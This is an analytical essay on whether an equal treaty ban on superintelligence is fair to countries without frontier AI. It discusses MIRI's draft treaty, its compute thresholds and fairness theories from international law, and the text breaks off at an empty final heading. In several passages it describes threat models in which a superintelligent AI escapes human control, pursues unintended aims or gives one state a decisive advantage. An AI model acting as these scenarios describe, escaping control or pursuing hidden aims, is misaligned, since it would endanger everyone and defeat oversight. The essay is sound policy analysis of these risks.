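# Whether an equal ban on superintelligence is fair to countries without frontier AI

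## What an equal ban is and what fairness could mean

An equal ban on superintelligence is a proposed treaty rule that would forbid every state, on the same terms, from developing artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have called for one, mostly because they think nobody could control such a system. Whether the ban would be fair is a separate question, which arises because countries would enter the treaty from very different positions. Companies in the United States and China train most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of a given time. Most other countries, including some rich ones, have no company or public body that trains such models. The ban would apply the same rule to every country, but a few would still hold most of the world's AI chips,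 models and researchers.

### Superintelligence and the reasons for banning it

Definitions of superintelligence agree on the basic idea but differ in the details. The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" in its preamble, which a signatory reproduces in the essay *The perpetual technological cage*. The Statement's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a slightly lower threshold of "most" cognitive tasks. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, defines it by power, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. An inspector could not use any of these definitions to decide which data centre to close, so draft treaties rely on things that people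 can count, such as chips and calculations.

The case for a ban starts from how developers make these systems. They run a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and they cannot tell from those weights what the model will aim at. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers are not on track to solve this problem before somebody builds a superintelligence, and that one with the wrong aims could kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. These figures are opinions, since there is no superintelligence to test, but the argument only requires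 that the risk be substantial and fall on everyone, whoever builds the system. That is why the ban would apply to every country. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

### The calls for a ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, released the Statement. Its one sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Hardin lists signatories from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans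 wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, unregulated course.

The prohibition could therefore be lifted if both conditions were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The sentence contains nothing about treaties, thresholds or enforcement. It also leaves open whose public has to buy in, and neither condition concerns who would benefit once the prohibition ended.

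ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, asks the United States to prohibit the technology at home and then negotiate a treaty on the principle of "trust but verify". Each member would enforce the ban in its own territory, and members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti thinks this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also bind every state party but cover more systems, since its category of dangerous systems includes human-level AI.

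Several British politicians have argued for a ban on security grounds. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to agree to prohibit it. Lord Hunt, a former minister, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, saying that 98% of the world's nations have ratified it.

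Governments have mostly not backed a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister to support a national ban and to use the country's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, but the government declined to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation for a permanent national ban. Also in September, at the United Nations, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). A national ban restrains a country's own companies, but fairness between countries becomes an issue when the same rule applies to countries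 that never had such companies.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote a text for an equal ban in 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present it as an illustration of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice.

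Under Article I, each party agrees not to develop or deploy superintelligence, not to try to, and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the duty also covers activities that "materially advance" toward it. The rest of the draft defines that phrase in numbers, mostly in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and developers measure the size of a training run by how many it uses.

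The treaty forbids training new systems with more than 10^24 FLOP, or a million billion billion operations. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report it in advance, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval from on-site inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. Models that exist when the treaty takes effect may keep running, but nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it judges safe, such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

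That ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. They would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computation instead, with a margin for error. In practice, a ban on superintelligence would therefore also stop a country from training its own ordinary large model at the standard of 2025.

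Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia) would also have to sit in a declared site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster with one a well-funded university laboratory might own. The threshold is based on the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore do small experiments fairly easily, but a forbidden training run would be very slow.

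Limits on computation would not be enough on their own, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 after a little over four years, and the draft lets anyone use that amount without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal, and the draft encourages it.

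The permission to run old models is less secure than it looks. Scher and colleagues wrote it with the systems of 2025 in mind, which did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. They say that if an AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference (running models already trained) as well as training. This condition matters a lot for countries that would depend on other people's models.

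The treaty has unlimited duration, though its drafters expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a science of AI alignment with a years-long record of success. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. There would be a presumption against selling AI chips to a state that never joined, and members could use force against it as a last resort if there were credible evidence that it was building a superintelligence. The drafters admit that the plan forgoes beneficial AI and carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they judge a race to superintelligence to be worse.

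What makes this an equal ban is the phrase "each Party". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, on which MIRI modelled parts of its text, is a tiered treaty: it lets some named states do what it forbids to others. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and lets them keep their arsenals while every other member promises never to acquire any. The first article of that treaty accordingly opens with a duty of "each nuclear-weapon State". MIRI's Article I has no such class. It could hardly have one, since nobody owns a superintelligence for the treaty to tolerate. The Chemical Weapons Convention is equal in the same sense, although some of its members did have stockpiles and had to destroy them. (The draft is less even-handed about who runs the system, which it leaves at first to the United States and China.)

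### Formal equality and substantive fairness

A treaty has formal equality when the same rule applies to every state. International law relies heavily on this idea. The first principle listed in the United Nations Charter is the sovereign equality of all members, so Tuvalu and China have the same legal status as states. Substantive fairness is more demanding because it requires that the rule's effects be justifiable to each state it binds, given their different positions.

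A rule that applies to everyone can still burden only one group. The standard illustration comes from *The Red Lily* (1894), a novel by the French writer Anatole France, in which a character ironically praises the majestic equality of the law, which forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread. The rich never wanted to do these things, so the law burdens only the poor.

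Anatole France's joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges only partly fits a ban on superintelligence. The law in the joke burdens the poor, but this ban seems at first to burden the strong countries, which want to build superintelligence and might succeed. It would take a real option away from the United States and China, but not from Malawi. However, the rich man in the joke also has a bed to go home to. Similarly, states with frontier AI would keep the models and chip factories they had when the treaty took effect, while latecomers could not build their own equivalents. Whether the lost option or the retained advantage matters more depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what one takes fairness to be.

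In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck tried to make fairness the central question about international rules. He splits fairness into legitimacy, which depends on whether a rule is made and applied through a proper process, and distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with what. The two can conflict, because a proper process usually protects settled expectations and justice sometimes requires upsetting them. Franck observes that arguments from fairness do not always favour stability. For example, a claim of unjust enrichment can defeat a contract, and a fundamental change of circumstances can defeat a treaty. He also borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which anyone who defends an inequality must show that it benefits those with less as well as those with more.

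Both points matter for a ban that might last decades. Suppose a government accepts the treaty because AI looks dangerous, and twenty years later the danger has receded but chips and models are divided among countries much as before. On Franck's view, that government could fairly ask to renegotiate the treaty, even though it signed freely and nobody broke a promise to it.

Differential treatment is a legal tool for reconciling states' equal sovereignty with their unequal circumstances. A treaty may give poorer states lighter duties, later deadlines, or money and technology to help them comply. *Differential Treatment in International Law* (Cullet, 1999) presented it as a move towards a new paradigm in relations between states. In a later chapter, Cullet describes it as a way to rebalance some of the most visible inequalities between states that are formally equal but differ greatly in size,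 power and natural resources. Its best-known form is the environmental law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share the duty to protect the environment, each according to its circumstances. By 2016, when Cullet published *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, negotiators had been writing differentiation into environmental treaties for a couple of decades.

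A climate treaty can let a poor country emit more for some years, because the damage builds up gradually from everybody's emissions and a small extra amount changes little. But the people who want superintelligence banned believe that a single one, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, no country can have a lighter duty or a later deadline under a ban. The agreement could then treat countries differently only in its other terms, such as access to AI, money, or a share in the decisions.

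### Three baselines

Whether a ban helps or harms a country depends on what the ban is compared with, and people in this debate often use different baselines without noticing. One baseline is today's distribution, or what the country has now. Another is the future without a ban, in which companies keep building AI and the results, good or terrible, follow. The third is a just distribution, in which the country has what it is owed.

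An example shows how much the choice matters. Countries A and B have equal populations, but only A has frontier AI. The figures are invented and give yearly income per person in dollars.

| Situation | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Today | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| In 20 years, with a ban | 75,000 | 6,000 |
| In 20 years, no ban and no catastrophe | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| In 20 years, with a ban and a just division | 69,000 | 12,000 |

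Under the ban, each person in B ends up 2,000 better off than today, but 3,000 worse off than if AI development continued and went well. If justice requires the division in the last row, B ends up 6,000 short. The complaint in that case is that the ban left an injustice in place, and perhaps made it harder to correct, even if the ban didn't cause it.

In the example, "worse" could mean that people in B are poorer or that they are further behind A. A's income is 15 times B's today, and would be 12.5 times B's with the ban and 20 times without it. On the second baseline, the ban makes people in B poorer but narrows the gap between them and A. Someone who cares about poverty and someone who cares about domination could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same two rows.

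The third row leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that a future without a ban kills everyone, and count that outcome as an income of zero. B's expected income without the ban is then (1 − *p*) × 9,000, which falls below 6,000 only when *p* is greater than one third. Scher and colleagues treat a 10% chance as already unacceptable, but at 10% B's expected income is 8,100, so on expected income alone B still does better without the ban. Income is a hopeless way to count the deaths of everyone in the country, so the defence of the ban rests on how one weighs survival against poverty, which an income table cannot settle.

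Most advocates of a ban argue from the second baseline. Browne, for example, claims that no state has an interest in an uncontrollable technology, and MIRI judges that racing would be worse. *The perpetual technological cage* extends the argument to distribution, claiming that unless superintelligence comes about under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the upside. Cullet's differential treatment builds on ideas of global distributive justice and belongs with the third baseline.

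Each of these comparisons has a problem. Today's distribution is the easiest to observe, but using it as the measure assumes that present holdings are fair, which is often what is in dispute. The future without a ban has to be forecast, and people who disagree about *p* or about how far the benefits of AI would spread are comparing the ban with different futures. A just distribution requires a theory of justice, and governments have never agreed on one. The future without a ban is the right comparison for judging what the ban itself does, because it isolates the difference the ban makes. It cannot settle whether the treaty as a whole is fair, since a treaty can leave a country better off than no treaty would and still give it far less than it could reasonably ask for.

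### Fair outcomes and fair procedure

All of that concerns outcomes. Franck's other component of fairness, legitimacy, concerns procedure, and a ban can be fair in one respect but not the other. If every government in the world voted, one state one vote, for a ban that left the distribution of income from AI unchanged, the procedure would be hard to fault, but the result may still be unjust. If two governments instead wrote the treaty, imposed it on the rest, and paid generously into a fund for poorer countries, people there might benefit and still reasonably resent not being consulted.

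The existing proposals cover safety in more detail than whose agreement they need. Public buy-in is one of the Statement's two conditions, but the poll FLI published with it covered only Americans. Under MIRI's draft, each state is free to sign or stay out, as is normal for treaties. But a state that stayed out would go without AI chips and might face sanctions from a coalition led by the two strongest AI powers. If a government signed on those terms, that would be some evidence that it preferred joining to being shut out, but only weak evidence that it thought the treaty was fair.

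## The view that an equal ban is already fair

People who think an equal ban is already fair argue that someone in a country without frontier AI has good reason to want the ban even if nobody offers that country anything in return. Most of them make this point in passing while arguing that superintelligence could kill everyone, so a reader has to piece the case together. They claim that the ban ends a risk that people in these countries never agreed to take, takes less from them than from the countries leading in AI, and spares them a future in which one state dominates all the others. These claims depend on different facts, so one could be wrong even if the others are right.

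### A danger that nobody agreed to run

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the best-known version of the argument from imposed risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company in California built a superintelligence and lost control of it, she could die along with everyone else. She took no part in the project, nobody asked her about it, and she can't escape the risk by going somewhere else.

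Defenders of a ban add that the girl would share the risk but could expect little of the profit, most of which would stay in the United States and China. On this view, building superintelligence wrongs her much as a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he happens to miss. A ban makes other people stop endangering her, and people don't normally owe compensation for stopping.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a legal version of the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, where they argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty when the possible harm is serious and irreversible, to the human right to life. That right binds only states, but it requires them to protect people from threats as well as to refrain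 from killing them, so a government would have to restrain the AI companies on its territory. Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. The duty they derive is also only to regulate, and a government might meet it with something milder than a ban.

How strong the moral argument is depends on the size of the risk and on who would get the gains. A little algebra helps here. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a halt would be in a superpower's own interest. They count the benefit of safely winning the race as 1 and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as *C*, and they set the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Their model contains only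 two superpowers, but its units also work for a bystander. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe and *s* the share of the winner's benefit that reaches a given country. Compared with a world without superintelligence, the gamble pays for that country only if

(1 − *p*) × *s* > *p* × *C*.

At a 15% risk, a country sure of winning (*s* = 1) comes out ahead if *C* is below about 5.7. A country that gets a tenth of the benefit comes out ahead only if *C* is below about 0.57. Between those values, only the leader has a selfish reason to gamble, and the bystander's complaint against the leader is strongest. If *C* is 100, both should refuse, and the girl in Azerbaijan has the same complaint as a girl in Ohio. If the risk is 0.1%, even the country with a tenth of the benefit comes out ahead if *C* is below about 100.

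People dispute both inputs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* sets out the sceptical view of the risk, which is that AI will behave much like earlier technologies. It warns that drastic interventions based on the idea that superintelligence would be hard to control could make things much worse, and it recommends building resilience instead. It gives a reason to lower *p* but offers no probabilities to show by how much.

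An essay from the research group Forethought describes how the gains from AI might spread to other countries. AI produces value only when combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition among AI companies also pushes prices down, foreign customers could get much of the surplus. But the essay opens with the possibility that the United States will produce 99% of world GDP, so this outcome is not assured, and it depends on other countries keeping their access to the best models.

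Even if the likely benefits to the girl outweigh the risks, she has not consented to the gamble. But a right not to face it at all, however good the odds, would also rule out airlines, power stations and new medicines, which put people at some risk without asking them. Bostrom and colleagues add a similar caution to their own principle because they don't want it to stifle useful experiments. They conclude from the Azerbaijani example that the girl should get a fair portion of the benefits if things turn out well. She has to be compensated in the futures where people survive, since nobody can compensate the dead.

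That is an argument for sharing benefits, and defenders of a ban have a decent answer to it. If nobody imposes the risk, there is nothing to compensate. But this answer works only while the ban lasts, and the Statement and MIRI's draft both allow for it to end. Even a careful project would then carry some risk, so the girl or her grandchildren would again have a claim to compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might want to deal with concentrated power before they lift the halt, but they leave this as an option.

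### Who gives something up

A simpler argument is that an equal ban already places a heavier burden on powerful countries. Under a prohibition, a country gives up whatever it would otherwise have done. Malawi gives up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, because it almost certainly wouldn't have built it anyway. The United States would give up a technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, along with damage to industry and financial markets. Their draft also requires the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to pay for the regular budget. Data centres that used to train frontier models might also get the closest monitoring. If fairness means that stronger countries should carry more of the burden, defenders can say that an equal ban is already fair.

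The argument is weaker for rich countries that have no frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market weight, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy their models. Such places could perhaps develop frontier models themselves. In an interview that Tom Reed posted, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies something like $500 billion over four years. The Forethought essay advises against trying, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. Germany and Japan still have this option in some form, unlike Malawi, though it is expensive and may well fail.

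A more serious difficulty is that nobody could enforce a ban that covered only superintelligence. To make compliance verifiable, MIRI's draft treaty also restricts chips, factories and research that countries want for other reasons. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, subject to tracking, but every sale of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or later leave the treaty. The Council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at a level that replaces old ones and allows modest growth. Countries that already have AI chip factories could keep running them under supervision, but a country that wanted its first would need permission from the United States and China.

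The research rules have a similar slant, because they restrict advances, such as cheaper training methods, that would most help countries with few chips and no giant data centres. If the treaty's technical body classed a piece of such research as prohibited, members could not fund, publish or teach it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country develops and uses AI in line with its own interests. Chatham House also suggests that middle powers work with leading companies on smaller, more efficient models. MIRI's treaty could prohibit some of that work.

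Scher and colleagues have replies to most of this. Research on particular applications would stay legal. A university whose chips had to move to a monitored data centre could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The rule for factory equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory makes chips for many, so a state could join, build up its industry and then withdraw. These are good reasons for the restrictions if one takes the danger seriously, but the restrictions would still be a burden. The burden argument is therefore strong for the promise not to build superintelligence but rather weak for the rules that enforce it.

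### The future without a ban

A defender can accept all of those disadvantages and answer that the alternative is much worse. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* describes an alternative in which AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI. From then on, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it becomes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other state could resist. The model has three possible endings: one state wins, humans lose control of the AI, or a rival that sees itself falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war.

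Countries outside the race do badly in all of them. They have little chance of competing and cannot make a superpower stop by themselves. Their remaining option is the strategy termed the "Vassal's Wager" in the model, in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes for a good outcome. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of picking the winner is 50% and the chance of meeting each of the other two conditions is 80%. The wager then succeeds about one time in three (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32). Even then, the country has no recourse if its patron later decides to ignore its sovereignty.

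Chatham House describes a similar alignment much more favorably, as a deal in which a state commits fully to one superpower's ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Much of the difference between the two accounts depends on whether the superpower would still need its allies after building superintelligence. A country that supplies chips, bases or customers can bargain today, but a superpower with a decisive strategic advantage may not need any of them.

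It is uncertain whether anyone would get such an advantage. The model's own forecast becomes much vaguer if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but report disagreement about this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spying to soon eliminate any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were mistaken. Their reply is a reason to worry about war, but it gives little support to the claim that one state would permanently rule the rest.

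Even if the forecast is right and a ban would be better for these countries than a race, its terms could still be unfair, because a desperate person can gain from a terrible bargain. In an English case of 1903, the master of a tug refused to give a rope to a ship in danger of collision for less than £1,000. The captain agreed, which was better than losing his ship, but the judge set the agreement aside and awarded £200. MIRI's draft might likewise be better than a race, but the same draft with a shared fund or looser rules on factories might be too. The harms of a race therefore give no reason to choose one version over the other.

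The defenders' best response is that negotiators who try to settle the distribution of income from AI before they stop the race may fail at both. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and makes monitoring harder. This is a good reason not to hold up a treaty over a dispute about money, but a much weaker reason to leave out terms that would place little burden on the leaders and take no extra time to agree on.

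### A ban that starts without the superpowers

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the Vassal's Wager to Conjecture, an AI safety organisation, and ControlAI. The same groups followed it with a plan for escaping the wager. Most proposals rely on Washington and Beijing to lead, but this plan calls for middle powers to form a coalition first and use it to push the superpowers into a monitoring system such as the one in MIRI's draft.

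Members would rely mainly on trade measures, putting export controls on AI-related hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from non-members. A state that continued dangerous research outside the monitoring system would face penalties escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and act together, so that a superpower could not easily single one of them out for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.

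The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Its designers want the coalition to be strong enough to put pressure on a superpower, but small enough to form without one. Waiting for the threshold also protects the first signatories, who would otherwise provoke much stronger states while the coalition was still small. After that, each new member is supposed to make staying out less attractive, until the superpowers prefer to join.

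The population requirement matters for fairness because it would give poorer countries some bargaining power over the terms from the start, which they would not have if the United States and China wrote the treaty. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together easily pass 20% of world GDP, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people. They would need at least one very populous partner, and outside the two superpowers that almost certainly means poorer countries. The European Union and India alone would roughly meet both conditions. However, a coalition of rich countries and India could still ignore what Malawi wants.

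The plan also changes who carries the burden. Members that restricted imports of AI services would lose American and Chinese products that their hospitals and companies may already use, and would risk retaliation. Leicht calls the paper admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, and thinks it shows that they can't be stopped. In his view the strategy is all-in with no way out, any member that defects stands to gain a lot, and overstretched governments would have to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. He would rather they built up their own AI strategies and defences against misuse. The designers could say that survival is a national interest, which is true if they are right about the risk, but each country would still prefer that the others made the sacrifices.

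### MIRI's answer on reluctant states

Any such treaty has to deal with governments that don't want it. MIRI argues that a government which understood the threat would be desperate to sign, because superintelligence would kill its builders too. The argument appears in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies. It thinks people who expect some state to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. MIRI admits that a reckless government might take that bet, but believes the real odds are much worse.

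Deterrence is the answer for a government that stays unconvinced. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a sceptical leader would probably not try. MIRI accepts that deterrence could mean using military force, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

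The game theory is broadly consistent with MIRI's answer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, both superpowers choose to pause once they think losing control would be bad enough. If they think it would be less bad, one possible outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake. As a defence of fairness, though, MIRI's answer gives a reason only to governments that share its estimate of the danger, and relies on a threat for the others. A lower estimate can be reasonable. Roussel and colleagues note that median expert forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, the same figure MIRI gives to its imaginary reckless state.

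Defenders have a better reply for countries that would not win the race anyway. Such a country can have reason to refuse the gamble on superintelligence without believing that it means certain death. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the country expects a tenth of the winner's benefit, it should still refuse if catastrophe is more than about twice as bad as winning is good.

But a government in Brasília or Nairobi that hesitates over the treaty probably wants a chip industry, or freedom for its universities to work on cheaper ways to train models, rather than superintelligence. MIRI's answer about suicide does not address those concerns. Scher and colleagues come closer when they list incentives for joining, including security, access to AI infrastructure, and the ability to own and make AI chips without other states moving to stop them. The last of these would only let members keep doing,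 under supervision, something that no treaty now forbids.

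## The view that an equal ban preserves an unfair distribution

Other people compare a ban with a just distribution rather than with a race. They argue that the world owes poorer countries room to develop, and that a ban would make permanent the advantage of the few countries that have already grown strong on the technologies it would restrict. Most of their arguments predate any AI treaty and come from human rights law and climate politics. The law has less force than its wording suggests, and the climate arguments only partly apply to AI.

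### The right to development

In the 1960s and 1970s, newly independent states complained that political independence had not made them economically independent. Kéba M'Baye, a Senegalese jurist, proposed a human right to development in 1972, and the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) proclaimed it for "every human person and all peoples". The preamble describes equality of opportunity for development as a prerogative of both nations and individuals. Under Article 3, states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, and under Article 4, developing countries should get effective international help. Under Article 7, states should spend what they save through disarmament on development, especially in developing countries.

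Article 7 of the Declaration comes closest to covering an agreed halt to a dangerous technology, but it fits AI badly because disarmament frees money in defence budgets, whereas most of the money freed by a ban would belong to AI companies and their investors. Defenders of a ban can also quote the Declaration, since its preamble treats international peace and security as essential to the right to development.

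The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to 1, with the United States against and eight states abstaining, including Japan, Britain and West Germany. Such declarations aren't legally binding, and Surya Subedi's introductory note to the *Declaration on the Right to Development* points out that this one prescribes no specific course of action. *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* (Mussi, 2026) describes the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights as the only treaty that recognises the right, although Subedi also lists an article of the Arab Charter on Human Rights. In 2009 the commission that oversees the African Charter found that Kenya had violated the right by evicting the Endorois people from their land. But that was a community's claim against its own government, which is very different from a claim by Kenya against the United States over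 AI chips.

A UN working group finished a draft treaty in 2023 that would make the right to development binding worldwide. In November 2024 the Cuban delegate, speaking about the Non-Aligned Movement's hopes for the draft, expected a "complex process", according to Global Policy UN Watch's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024). Mussi thinks the draft's future is uncertain. She notes that it contains no explicit duty to transfer or redistribute resources, so even a ratified version would probably not entitle a poorer country to chips or money.

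### The right to take part in science

The right to science has a firmer basis because it comes from a treaty. Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The two countries that matter most for a ban are China and the United States. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so it has no duty under Article 15.

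The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interpreted this right in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). Its comments carry weight with lawyers but do not bind states. The committee rejects a rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that only consumes the results. It says people also have a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction. A treaty that gave Kenyans access to American chatbots but stopped Kenyan researchers from studying training methods would therefore respect only part of the right.

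States may limit the right only if the limit has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare and is proportionate. To be proportionate, a limit should be the least restrictive measure that would work, and its burdens should not outweigh its benefits. Limits on the content of research require strict justification. A measure that sets the right back should last only as long as necessary, and disadvantaged groups should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

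The committee has applied this test to the drug control treaties, an existing set of worldwide prohibitions. It regards the treaties' ban on research into controlled substances as a limit on the right to science. It found that states had classified some substances as harmful and medically worthless without enough evidence, and asked them to revise the classifications regularly.

A superintelligence treaty would face the same test. Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim, and if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, it is hard to name a milder measure that would work. The restrictions on research are harder to justify. A government could ask why its universities cannot publish work on cheaper training when inspectors already monitor every large cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues would answer that cheaper training eventually makes limits on chips useless. That is a serious answer,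 but it justifies restricting only particular kinds of research, and only while the danger lasts. A treaty of unlimited duration would need regular reviews to stay within those bounds.

The committee also supports parts of the case for a ban. It wants states to make multilateral agreements against dangerous technologies, and mentions AI-based autonomous weapons. In explaining the precautionary principle, it counts a harm as unacceptable if someone imposes it without adequately considering the human rights of the people affected, which fits the position of the girl in Azerbaijan fairly well. So the right to science does not rule out a ban, but it favours a narrow one with regular reviews. The committee separately expects richer states to support scientific education and research in developing countries.

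### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known statement of differentiated responsibilities. It gives two reasons why developed countries should do more to protect the environment: their societies put more pressure on it, and they have more technology and money. The declaration does not bind states. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the United States filed a written statement rejecting any reading of Principle 7 that implied international obligations or liabilities for itself, or that reduced the responsibilities of developing countries. The statement also opposed the right to development in Principle 3.

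The principle later gained legal weight through the climate treaties. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the principle guides the interpretation of environmental law even beyond the treaties that mention it, but creates no new obligations. A treaty on AI would not be environmental law, so its negotiators would have to write the principle into the text.

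The Court's reasoning may still apply where the law doesn't. The Court relied on the history of emissions, since every state has contributed to climate change but some have contributed vastly more. Nobody can compile a similar history for superintelligence. The argument from capacity doesn't need one, because the United States can afford to pay more than Malawi whatever either did in the past. The Court also placed states along a spectrum instead of in two groups, with countries that have developed a lot since 1992 in between. An AI treaty would need a similar spectrum, since China often negotiates as a developing country but trains frontier models.

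### Subsistence, luxury and grandfathering

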